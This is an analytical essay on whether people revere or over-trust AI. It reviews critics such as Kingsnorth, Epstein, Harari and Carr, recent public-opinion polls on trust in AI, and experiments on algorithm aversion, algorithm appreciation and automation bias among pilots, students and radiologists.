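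### Does talk of gods flatter AI?

The 2023 essay warns against trusting machines, but it also shows how a critic of AI can credit it with too much by trusting what a chatbot says about its own desires. Kingsnorth describes a conversation in which Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, told a journalist that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. He thought the transcript gave the impression of "some being struggling to be born". A more ordinary explanation is that Sydney had learned from human writing, which includes many stories about computers that want to be free, and had produced another.

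Barbour points out that Silicon Valley's religious language may be no more than its usual hyperbole, and that marketers have long presented their products as divine. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that working on its models feels like "being on the side of the angels". If this is advertising, critics who denounce AI as a false god are repeating the marketers' religious language.

The reply to the charge of flattery is that people who call something an idol mean it is less than its worshippers think. The Vatican describes AI as fallible and "a pale reflection of humanity". It quotes the Book of Wisdom, in which the man who makes an idol is better than the thing he worships, because he has lived and the idol never has. This answers the charge more convincingly for the Vatican than for Kingsnorth.

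If an argument against deferring to AI depends on AI's limited abilities, it gets weaker whenever AI improves, as Wiener's case for human translators did. The Vatican's argument about mercy is much less vulnerable to this than its statement that AI lacks "the ability to think."

### Can anything be a religion?

In *Tech Agnostic*, Greg Epstein, an atheist and the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, defines religion as the combination of institutions, rituals, values, beliefs and so on through which people bind themselves together and find meaning. He argues that technology now does this for more people than any church. He compares the many people who reach for their phones on waking to an Orthodox Jew who begins the day with prayers. He also likens company mottos such as Google's "don't be evil" to commandments, and points to founders' promises to transform society. Epstein says he means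 the comparison both literally and as a metaphor.

Epstein was a little clearer when he spoke to Hendrix (2024), in *Salvation, Abundance, Apocalypse*. He wants people to be as sceptical of technology as they already are of other people's gods. He isn't claiming that Silicon Valley as a whole worships AI, as Levandowski proposed to, though he wishes Levandowski were more of an isolated case. On this reading, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's promise that people will upload their minds and escape death is a doctrine of heaven, and warnings that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity are a doctrine of hell. Epstein says frightened people will follow anyone who claims to know the way out. That is a reason to be cautious about the person making the claim, but people still need to find out whether the danger is real. Epstein says he can't tell which of the prophecies will come true, which is why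 he calls himself an agnostic.

Epstein raises the objection that almost anything resembles a religion if examined for long enough. When he asked people for other examples, they suggested the Grateful Dead, veganism, small talk, elk hunting and South Indian cinema. He replies that these are at best "minor to middling cults", whereas technology has billions of customers who use it almost every minute.

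Technology's size shows that it is important, but not that it is a religion, since billions of people also depend on plumbing. Barbour thinks the comparison explains something at first but becomes forced as Epstein looks for every possible parallel. Barbour adds that businessmen and economists were presenting capitalism as a moral project long before Google, and that Adam Smith's "invisible hand" was already a secular version of divine Providence.

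A better defence is that the comparison can suggest what evidence to look for. Some religious movements have outlived a failed prophecy by moving the date. If admirers of technology did the same, their trust would be fixed enough to make "worship" a fair description. Epstein complains that nobody can check Kurzweil's predictions because they always fall a little way out of sight, "never next month". That is slightly unfair, since Kingsnorth reports that Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and to begin merging with humans in 2045. The first date is close enough for Epstein to see how admirers of technology respond to the result.

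The objection is more damaging to Kingsnorth. Charles Carman, reviewing his collected essays in The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, finds that Kingsnorth describes the Machine variously as an impulse, a spiritual presence, an economy and a product of city life, and counts Thomas Aquinas among its builders. Carman writes that some of the grander claims are too vague to call correct or incorrect. He nevertheless half defends them with an Agatha Christie story, "The Cornish Mystery", in which Mrs Pengelley tells Hercule Poirot that somebody is slowly poisoning her, and she dies before he acts the next day. Carman argues that slow harm is always ambiguous and that people who wait for certainty will wait too long. But Mrs Pengelley, though right about the poison, wrongly suspected her husband, so the story supports acting early on a warning more than it supports Kingsnorth's account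 of what is causing the harm.

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a version of the argument that is specific enough to be proved wrong. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he describes "dataism", a creed that values everything by how much it contributes to data processing. He argues that people once looked to gods for authority and then to their own feelings, and that they will turn to algorithms once algorithms know them better than they know themselves. He cites a study in which a computer model predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire from their Facebook "likes". The model's predictions were more accurate than a colleague's when it used ten likes, and more accurate than a spouse's when it used about three hundred.

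Harari's argument makes the deference claim with hardly any of the excess claim, since his dataists defer to the algorithm because it performs better. He doesn't recommend dataism, and he doubts that living things are only data-processors. The argument is weakest where it moves from the questionnaire to the rest of life. Success at predicting how a woman will describe herself does not show that a model can tell her whom to marry, and anyone who let it make that decision because of the questionnaire would be trusting it to excess.

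### Dependence without worship

Nicholas Carr, an American writer on technology, makes the argument without religious language in *The Glass Cage* (2014). According to the review in The New Atlantis, he begins with the limits of human attention. People find it hard to keep watching something that almost never goes wrong, so complacency and automation bias get worse as a system gets more reliable. When the system does fail, someone who was not paying attention and is out of practice has to take over.

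People can depend on machines without revering them. Carr reports that pilots have always been wary of ceding responsibility to machinery. They praise the safety that automation has brought and worry about losing their skills, and the autopilot still does most of the flying. Such pilots need time at the controls to keep their skills, and telling them to stop worshipping technology would be useless because they don't worship it.

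Carr also shows that two tools can do the same job but affect their users differently. Early spell checkers marked a doubtful word and left the writer to correct it, so the writer learned a little spelling. Autocorrect changes the word without pointing out the mistake, and the writer learns nothing. His reviewers say their own spelling has got worse, though they offer this only as an anecdote and acknowledge that people disagree about whether it matters.

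Carr cares most about losses that are harder to test than spelling. He thinks people are giving up a sense of agency and the satisfaction of skilled work, and that they underrate both because nobody can measure them. He may well be right, but unmeasurable losses are hard to weigh against a fall in plane crashes, and he gives little guidance on how much safety a pilot's satisfaction is worth.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, compares AI to a mirror in *The AI Mirror* (2024). A system trained on records of what people have said and done reproduces the patterns in those records, so it can produce an image of thought without thinking. People who mistake the image for a mind may decide it is wiser than they are and stop exercising their own judgement. Since the records all come from the past, a society that lets such systems make its decisions will tend to repeat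 that past, including its injustices, when it most needs to do something new.

The Vatican's "pale reflection" is nearly the same image as Vallor's mirror. But the Vatican fears that people will exalt humanity in the form of its own creation, while Vallor, like Anders in his writing on Promethean shame, worries more that they will think too little of themselves. Comparing AI to a mirror works for a system that ranks job applicants by who got hired before. It works less well for other systems, because a mirror shows only what is in front of it, and AI can come up with solutions that its programmers did not foresee, as *Antiqua et Nova* acknowledges.

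### Haven't people always said this?

In a 1492 essay, which he later had printed, the German abbot Johannes Trithemius urged monks to keep copying books by hand despite the printing press, partly because the work was good for their souls. People who think the alarm about AI is one more in a long series can cite his essay and King Thamus's complaint about writing, which Postman retold, since scholarship and thought survived both inventions.

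Carr's reviewers in The New Atlantis reply that people who believe they can always adapt may not see the need to set limits. The history also supports the sceptics less than they think, since Thamus was largely right that writing would weaken memory. Very few people can now recite an epic poem, though few mind, because writing gave them libraries. The list of past panics is also selective, since it leaves out warnings that proved correct, such as those about lead in petrol.

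Another reason to doubt that AI will turn out as writing did is that a chatbot can answer questions. In the same dialogue, Socrates complains that written words can't, and only repeat the same thing when asked what they mean. That was a real defect, but it left readers to decide whether a book was right. A chatbot will compare the book with its rivals and tell readers which to believe.

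## Does the public trust machines more than people?

Most Americans say they trust AI very little, and about half of them use chatbots. Their distrust suggests that they don't revere machines, but it doesn't refute the claim that they defer to them, since people can rely on machines they distrust. Researchers have also had people choose between a machine and a person, often with money at stake, and some of the results suggest that people are averse to relying on machines.

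### What people tell pollsters

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them every day. One in five used them for medical advice. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one.

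A month later, pollsters telephoned 1,397 adults and asked how much of the time they could trust information generated by AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 21% said most or almost all of the time, 49% said only some of the time and 27% said hardly ever. Quinnipiac combined the last two groups and concluded that trust was low. But someone with calibrated trust might also answer "only some of the time", having noticed that chatbots are good on some subjects and bad on others.

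The wording of the question matters a great deal. YouGov's *AI* (2026) polled 1,099 adult citizens about ten days after Quinnipiac finished, and 47% said they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information. About a fifth had said they trusted what AI told them in the Quinnipiac poll, which offered "most of the time" instead of "a fair amount". The figure also varies by task, and in the YouGov poll it fell to 32% for making unbiased decisions and 23% for making ethical ones.

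None of these questions compares machines with people, so none tests the deference claim directly. When pollsters make that comparison, people usually rate professionals above AI. Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026) describes a survey by Gallup and the investment firm Edward Jones in which fewer than one in three people had some or a great deal of confidence in AI's financial advice, compared with 79% for human advisers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, people compared AI with those who do the job for a living. For translation, 42% thought AI was better and 22% thought it worse. For diagnosing illness, 20% thought it better and 43% worse, and for therapy, 11% thought it better and 58% worse.

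AI's reputation is improving slowly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, found that Americans still rated AI below people on every task included in both the 2023 and 2026 surveys. Between those years, the share who thought AI drives worse than a person fell by seven points, and the share who thought it gives worse medical advice fell by five. Most of the shift was toward the view that AI does these things about as well as people, rather than better.

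AI does better against ordinary people. YouGov's July 2026 poll *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* found that 33% of respondents said AI could think better than the average person and 29% said worse. On questions of fact, AI led people by 44% to 18%. The poll also compared AI with 13 public figures and "you". The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one of the 14 whom more people placed above AI than below it, so more respondents rated AI above themselves than below. Some of the other answers were probably insults, since people rated AI especially highly against the opposing political party. But the pattern is plausible, because someone may think a chatbot knows more than they do but less than their doctor, and so might trust it over their own judgement but not over the doctor's.

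A Quinnipiac University poll asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, and then asked whose reading they would prefer to rely on. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose the human alone and 81% wanted both. One of the university's computer scientists took this as a sign of distrust. The 81% are hard to interpret, because two readers may catch problems that one would miss, and respondents weren't told whether the AI alone would be more accurate than the pair. It might be, since people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. The 14%, who outnumbered those choosing the AI alone by more than four to one, are easier to interpret, because they chose the reader they had been told to assume was less accurate.

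People are most reluctant to use AI when it would make the final decision. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults online in the summer of 2026. Although 72% had used a major AI tool, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without supervision who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For hiring, 34% would let it assist. The questions were hypothetical, and people may act differently in practice. Lenders have used automated credit scores for decades, and few borrowers seem to turn down a loan because a formula approved it.

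### Trust abroad

Most of these polls are American, and Americans are unusually suspicious of AI. Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and their colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Worldwide averages like this one hide large differences between countries. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the polling company Morning Consult's figures for net trust in ChatGPT, which is the percentage of people who trust it to do the right thing minus the percentage who don't. Net trust is 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. In the year to April 2026, it rose by almost 10 points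 in India and fell slightly in the United States and Canada.

The claim that people defer to machines may therefore apply more in Lagos than in London. But the comparison is rough, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach richer and more urban people, and because trusting a brand to do the right thing is different from preferring its answers to a person's.

People can also distrust AI for reasons that have little to do with its answers. Richard Edelman, whose public relations firm polled five countries on the subject, attributed the unease to fear for jobs and a poor understanding of what ordinary consumers gain (Edelman, 2025). He was writing in Fortune, partly to advise companies on winning people over.

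PRSA's *Edelman Trust Barometer* reports that 54% of people on low incomes and 44% of those on middle incomes in Edelman's 2026 survey believed that generative AI would leave them behind. Neither figure measures whether people doubt AI's accuracy, since a translator, for example, may fear for her job because she thinks the machine translates well.

### Why do people use what they don't trust?

In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance explains much of this gap. People often use a tool they doubt because it is free and quick, or because a mistake would do them little harm. Sometimes they hardly choose to use it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at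 the top of search results, which the search engine shows whether or not people want them.

Two other figures from the Melbourne survey come closer to supporting the claim that people trust machines too much. In the survey, 66% of respondents said they relied on AI's output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Not checking can be reasonable, because checking takes time that the tool was supposed to save. But people who made mistakes because of AI had at least one answer worth checking. Any deference here seems to come from haste more than from worship of technology.

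### Is it always other people who trust machines too much?

Critics who warn about the worship of technology are nearly always talking about other people. Members of the public also tend to see the problem in others rather than themselves. Pollsters don't seem to have asked directly whether other people will trust AI too much, but Morning Consult did ask who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. Laughlin reports that Americans gave themselves a net score of +16, their families +7 and their friends +5. Every institution scored below zero, with the federal government lowest at -28.

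People are also more likely to think AI could replace other workers than themselves. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, 23% of workers thought AI definitely or probably could do their own job as well as they did, and 29% thought it could do most other people's. Quinnipiac University found a wider gap between answers to two different questions: 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own obsolete.

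Psychologists call this the third-person effect, the tendency to think that other people are more easily influenced than oneself. W. Phillips Davison, an American sociologist, named it in 1983 after noticing it in people's beliefs about propaganda and the news. *Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry and the third-person effect* (2026) traces it to egocentric and optimistic biases and notes that it can lead people to support restricting what others see.

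Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, found in a national survey of 1,004 Americans that people believed they used ChatGPT more critically, ethically and efficiently than others did. The size of this gap depended on how much they thought they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew. The Rutgers survey suggests that perceived and actual knowledge can differ widely. Among daily users of AI, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works. But when daily users judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they averaged 49%, compared with 48% for all respondents and the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

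Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, showed 477 people in Britain examples of tools that alter people's messages, voices or appearance on video, and asked how likely they and others were to use them. The participants thought others were more likely to. Asking the two questions together might have invited a contrast, so in a second study, of 765 Americans, the researchers asked each person only one of them. The gap remained, with people putting their own likelihood of using the tools at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and other people's at 71.

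Both samples were representative, so the average respondent is also the average "other", and these averages can't both be right if people understood the questions in the same way. The gap alone doesn't show whether people overestimate others' use, as Purcell and colleagues conclude, or underestimate their own.

Later research gives some reason to suspect the second. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, participants underestimated how many people used chatbots to write messages.

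*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that on average they guessed 42.4%, and that they thought their own friends, relatives and colleagues less likely to do it than Americans in general. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) likewise found that people underestimate how often others use AI for simple tasks. Chatbots spread quickly between 2023 and 2026, so guesses that were too high in 2023 could easily have been too low by 2026.

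A scientist quoted in *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024) feared that others would use language models to write papers, but reported using one only for editing. Many of that scientist's colleagues presumably say the same. If nearly everyone thinks the danger lies with other people, either few people are in danger or many haven't noticed that they are. Widespread agreement with the worship argument is therefore poor evidence for it, though the argument could still be true even if people believe it out of vanity.

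### Seeing a machine make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on why people reject forecasts that are better than their own. It introduces them with the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. The driver would probably shrug off the mistake, but might hesitate to use a GPS again if it had made the same one.

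In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They read the applications of real business students and predicted each student's later performance as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. One group of participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw how accurate the model's were, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count in ten rounds that paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

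Most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose the model. Those who had seen it perform were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Some may have been defending their own judgement, so another experiment used an anonymous stranger as the human forecaster, and people still avoided the model after seeing its errors. In a later paper, the same researchers add that participants rejected the model even when they recognised that it did better on average.

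In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. This is underreliance, or trusting a machine less than its accuracy warrants. The characters in Forster's "The Machine Stops", by contrast, keep trusting the Machine as it fails.

The control group's results are less reassuring. Most of its members bet on the model, though their only evidence that it was any good was the researchers' description of it as sophisticated. The other groups saw the right answer after each of 15 forecasts. Outside a laboratory, people who ask a machine whom to hire or what is causing their headache may never learn the right answer. If seeing errors is what puts people off, many users of AI are in the same position as the control group.

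### A little control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (published in *Management Science* in 2018), found an easy way to make people more willing to use an algorithm, by letting them adjust its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 participants predicted how 20 real high school students had scored on a maths test. The researchers told them that they could use a model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Among the others, some could change each forecast by up to ten percentiles if they chose the model, and some could overrule ten of the twenty.

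People who could adjust the model were considerably more likely to choose it, and they made better forecasts as a result. The size of the adjustment the researchers allowed mattered surprisingly little. In a further experiment, people who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of it, and were more willing to use it again.

This is good for accuracy, but it complicates the advice to hold on to human judgement, because people seem content with a small say. Someone who can adjust a forecast by a few percentiles still gets nearly all of it from the machine, but feels less like a person taking orders. The 34% in the Rutgers survey who would let AI assist with hiring, but not decide, may be asking for an arrangement in which it mostly decides. In a supplementary experiment, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so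 the wish for control isn't specific to machine forecasts.

### Doctors and tsunamis

In medicine, people are averse to machines even when they haven't seen them make mistakes. In an experiment from "Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence" (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, and about 26% when a computer would. In other experiments, people were willing to pay less for automated care and took less notice of its accuracy.

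Longoni and her co-authors attribute this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat you as an average patient and miss whatever is unusual about you. People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted the AI more. The resistance went away when the researchers described the care as personalised, when the AI only supported a doctor's decision, and when the patient was someone else. That last result is related to the third-person effect, as people seem to accept a standard machine for others because they see them as more typical than themselves.

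César Hidalgo and his colleagues studied blame rather than choice. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), they wrote dozens of short scenarios in which either a person or a machine made the decision, and compared how Americans judged the two versions. In one, a tsunami is approaching a town, and a politician or a machine can either save half the people for certain or take an even chance of saving everyone. When the gamble failed, participants judged the machine more harshly than the politician, whom they credited with good intentions.

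According to Hidalgo, people judge other people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Readers of his scenarios judged machines more harshly when there was physical harm, and humans more harshly in many cases of unfair treatment, where they could suspect a bad motive. This helps to explain why people give the GPS no second chance, since they don't credit a machine with good intentions. People who blame machines harshly may therefore still be willing to rely on them, just as people who blame airlines harshly still fly.

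### How far do people move towards advice?

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore named the opposite result "algorithm appreciation" in 2019. They usually asked people to estimate something, gave them advice, and let them estimate again. All participants received the same number as advice, but half believed it came from an algorithm and half believed it came from other people.

Researchers measure the effect with a figure called the weight of advice:

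weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you guess from a photograph that a man weighs 150 pounds. You then receive advice that he weighs 170, and you change your guess to 158. You moved 8 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight you gave it is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. If the advice equals the first guess, the formula divides by zero and can't measure reliance.

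In Logg's photograph experiment, 202 participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from people. Only the label differed, so this is good evidence of deference.

Giving the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 isn't evidence of excessive trust. The best weight depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with you. If neither of you tends to guess too high or too low, and your errors are unrelated, it is your squared error divided by the sum of the two squared errors. For two equally good guessers this is 0.5. If you are typically out by 20 pounds and the adviser by 10, it is 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8. So unless the advice was worse than their own guesses, people who gave the algorithm 0.45 gave it slightly too little weight, and those who thought the advice came from other people gave it far too little.

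According to the summary in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), participants who scored higher on a maths test relied more on the algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer to algorithms out of ignorance. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own, and it didn't extend to experts. Seventy experts relied less on the algorithm than 301 laypeople did, and discounted advice of every kind.

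Logg and her colleagues found algorithm appreciation even when people predicted romantic attraction, where other researchers had expected aversion. Yet in a 2025 Pew survey, described in Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 66% of Americans said AI should not judge whether two people could fall in love. Predicting attraction in an experiment has much lower stakes than letting a machine choose your spouse, but people were still readier to use the advice than the poll would suggest.

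### When do people lean each way?

The two sets of experiments conflict partly because their designs differ. Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing its mistakes, while Logg's had mostly seen none. It also matters whose judgement the algorithm is compared with, since people who prefer it to a stranger's guess may not prefer it to an expert's or their own. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes that researchers' descriptions of the human and the algorithm affect how competent each seems, which can produce aversion to the algorithm in one study and appreciation of it in another.

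Trust also depends on the task. People are more averse to algorithms on subjective tasks that seem to need human insight, according to a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues summarised in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026). In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Jackson Lu of MIT and his co-authors build on this to propose a general rule that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't need a personal approach. Otherwise, they prefer the human.

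To test the rule, they gathered more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants in total, that compared preferences for AI and for humans in various settings. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task called for personal treatment. MIT Sloan reports that the results fitted the rule, with people preferring AI for tasks such as predicting sales. The rule also fits Longoni's patients, who stopped resisting AI once the care was personalised, and the Pew respondents, 74% of whom accepted a role for AI in weather forecasting.

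Coders rather than participants made the ratings, and the studies differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the two conditions. The rule also doesn't fit the responses to Quinnipiac's question about scans very well. Quinnipiac stipulated that the AI was more accurate, and reading a scan doesn't seem very personal, but hardly anyone chose the AI alone. Perhaps people didn't believe the AI was more accurate, or perhaps they feel that anything about their own body is personal.

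Averaged over all tasks, people respond slightly more favourably to humans than to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades of consumer research and found a small average effect of -0.21 standard deviations. If you picked at random one person who had dealt with an AI and one who had dealt with a human, the first would have the less favourable response about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion to AI depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

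The claim that people defer to machines holds for some tasks but not others. People tend to follow a machine when the question is factual, they think it knows more than the available human, they haven't seen it fail, and they keep some say in the result. They tend to resist when they have seen it make mistakes, when they are experts, or when the decision is about them. Most of this is sensible given what they believe about the machine, though those beliefs may be wrong. People who say they distrust chatbots may still follow one that is mistaken.

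People who want personal treatment may not prefer human advisers for long. Most of the studies behind the rule tested formulas and programs that treated everyone alike, whereas a chatbot can tailor its replies to a person's symptoms and earlier answers. If Longoni is right that people resist medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is unusual about them, they could come to trust a machine that seems to pay attention to them, even if it is no more accurate.

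## Do trained professionals follow machines into error?

Training does not reliably protect people from a machine that is wrong, even though experts in Jennifer Logg's experiments gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did. Since the early 1990s, researchers have given pilots, and later doctors, automated advice that was deliberately wrong, and many have followed it. The share who follow it ranges from a small minority to nearly everybody, depending on the task and on how the researchers count.

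### A fire in the simulator

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported how pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, where computer screens replace most of the dials, behaved when the automation failed. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. When the warning system signalled a fire that the other indicators did not show, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine.

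On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Shutting it down went against that rule, though it might look prudent, since an airliner can fly with one engine off and an engine fire can kill everyone on board. Some of the pilots also remembered seeing other signs, which the simulator had never displayed, so they seem to have thought they had followed their own rule. If this is faith in the machine, it is an odd sort, because a pilot who believed whatever appeared on the screen would not have needed to remember any other evidence.

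Every pilot in that study saw the false message, so it can't show how many would have made the same mistake without the automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Mosier and others that had a comparison group. Pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire, and an automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the wrong engine. Of the pilots with that checklist, 75% did so, three times the rate among those with a traditional checklist (25%).

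Mosier and colleagues also tried making some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had tried to make them so, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, and it may just mean that careful pilots both feel accountable and check the automation.

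### Better overall, worse when the aid failed

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether automation makes people less watchful by comparing people with and without an aid on the same events. The participants were 80 students, not pilots. Each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching several gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Over 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, stayed silent 6 times and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never did.

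| | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid is silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid is wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other two rows from the unaided group's total.)

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed about 3% of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, and 23% of them followed all six wrong instructions. Students with the aid still did better overall, because they gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it didn't.

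A student who ignored the gauges and always obeyed the aid would have scored 88. The real students scored 88.7, so watching the gauges themselves gained them less than one event in a hundred. They caught between five and six of the aid's twelve failures, but they also got about five events wrong when the aid was right. A student who followed the worship argument and ignored the aid would probably have scored about 84. These scores count all errors equally, though, and few people would care about eleven extra button presses if one of the silent failures had been a real engine fire.

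The students guessed that the aid gave notice of 81% of events on average, when it actually gave notice of 94%, and they also underestimated how often its instructions were right. They relied far too much on its wrong instructions even though their trust in it, as an attitude, was too low. Those who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. This gives some support to the evasion claim, although they answered after the flights and may have been describing what they had done rather than why.

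Airlines put two people in the cockpit partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that neither a co-pilot who shared the monitoring nor an instruction to verify everything the aid recommended made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error did reduce commission errors. She reports that a parallel simulator study with pairs of pilots also found automation bias.

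### Reading mammograms

Mammograms are hard to read. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 of them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

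Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right and helped considerably when it was wrong, but even very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

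The experiment doesn't show how much of this the suggestions caused because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers didn't measure how the radiologists performed without AI. If they would have graded 75% correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions greatly reduced their accuracy and the right ones hardly improved it. If they would have graded 50% correctly, the right suggestions helped a lot, and the wrong ones barely reduced the most experienced group's accuracy.

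A smaller study, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), did include readings without AI. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The additional misses are omission errors, like those the students made when their aid gave no alert. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the results don't show how often the AI misses cancers in routine screening.

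Something similar happened with the software that hospitals used before modern AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong prompts from computer-aided detection made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. It also cites a large study of screening in ordinary practice, where readers' overall accuracy was lower with the software (0.871) than without it (0.919). Accuracy here means the chance that a reader will rate a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without.

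The newer systems seem to have reversed that balance. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 with the usual two readers. Cancers that came to light between screenings were no more common, so the extra detections didn't come with more missed cancers. The radiologists may well have followed the AI into some errors, but if so, they made up for them in other cases.

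### When doctors change a right answer

Kate Goddard and her colleagues, who published a systematic review of automation bias in 2012, proposed measuring it by counting "negative consultations", in which someone changes a right answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. This excludes mistakes that the person would have made anyway. In the studies they reviewed, doctors made such changes in 6% to 11% of cases.

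*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI, which was very accurate on about half of the images and far off on the rest. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown. On those, the experts' average error fell from 15.3 percentage points to 12.2 with the AI's help. Without the countdown, it fell from 13.6 to 11.7.

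For some genetic tests it matters whether at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells, so the researchers also counted estimates that crossed that threshold. Of 560 assessments made with AI, 67 crossed it to agree with the AI. The change corrected the expert's error in 29 cases and introduced an error in 38, which gives the study's automation bias rate of 7%. The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but the changes that could affect a patient's treatment were wrong slightly more often than right.

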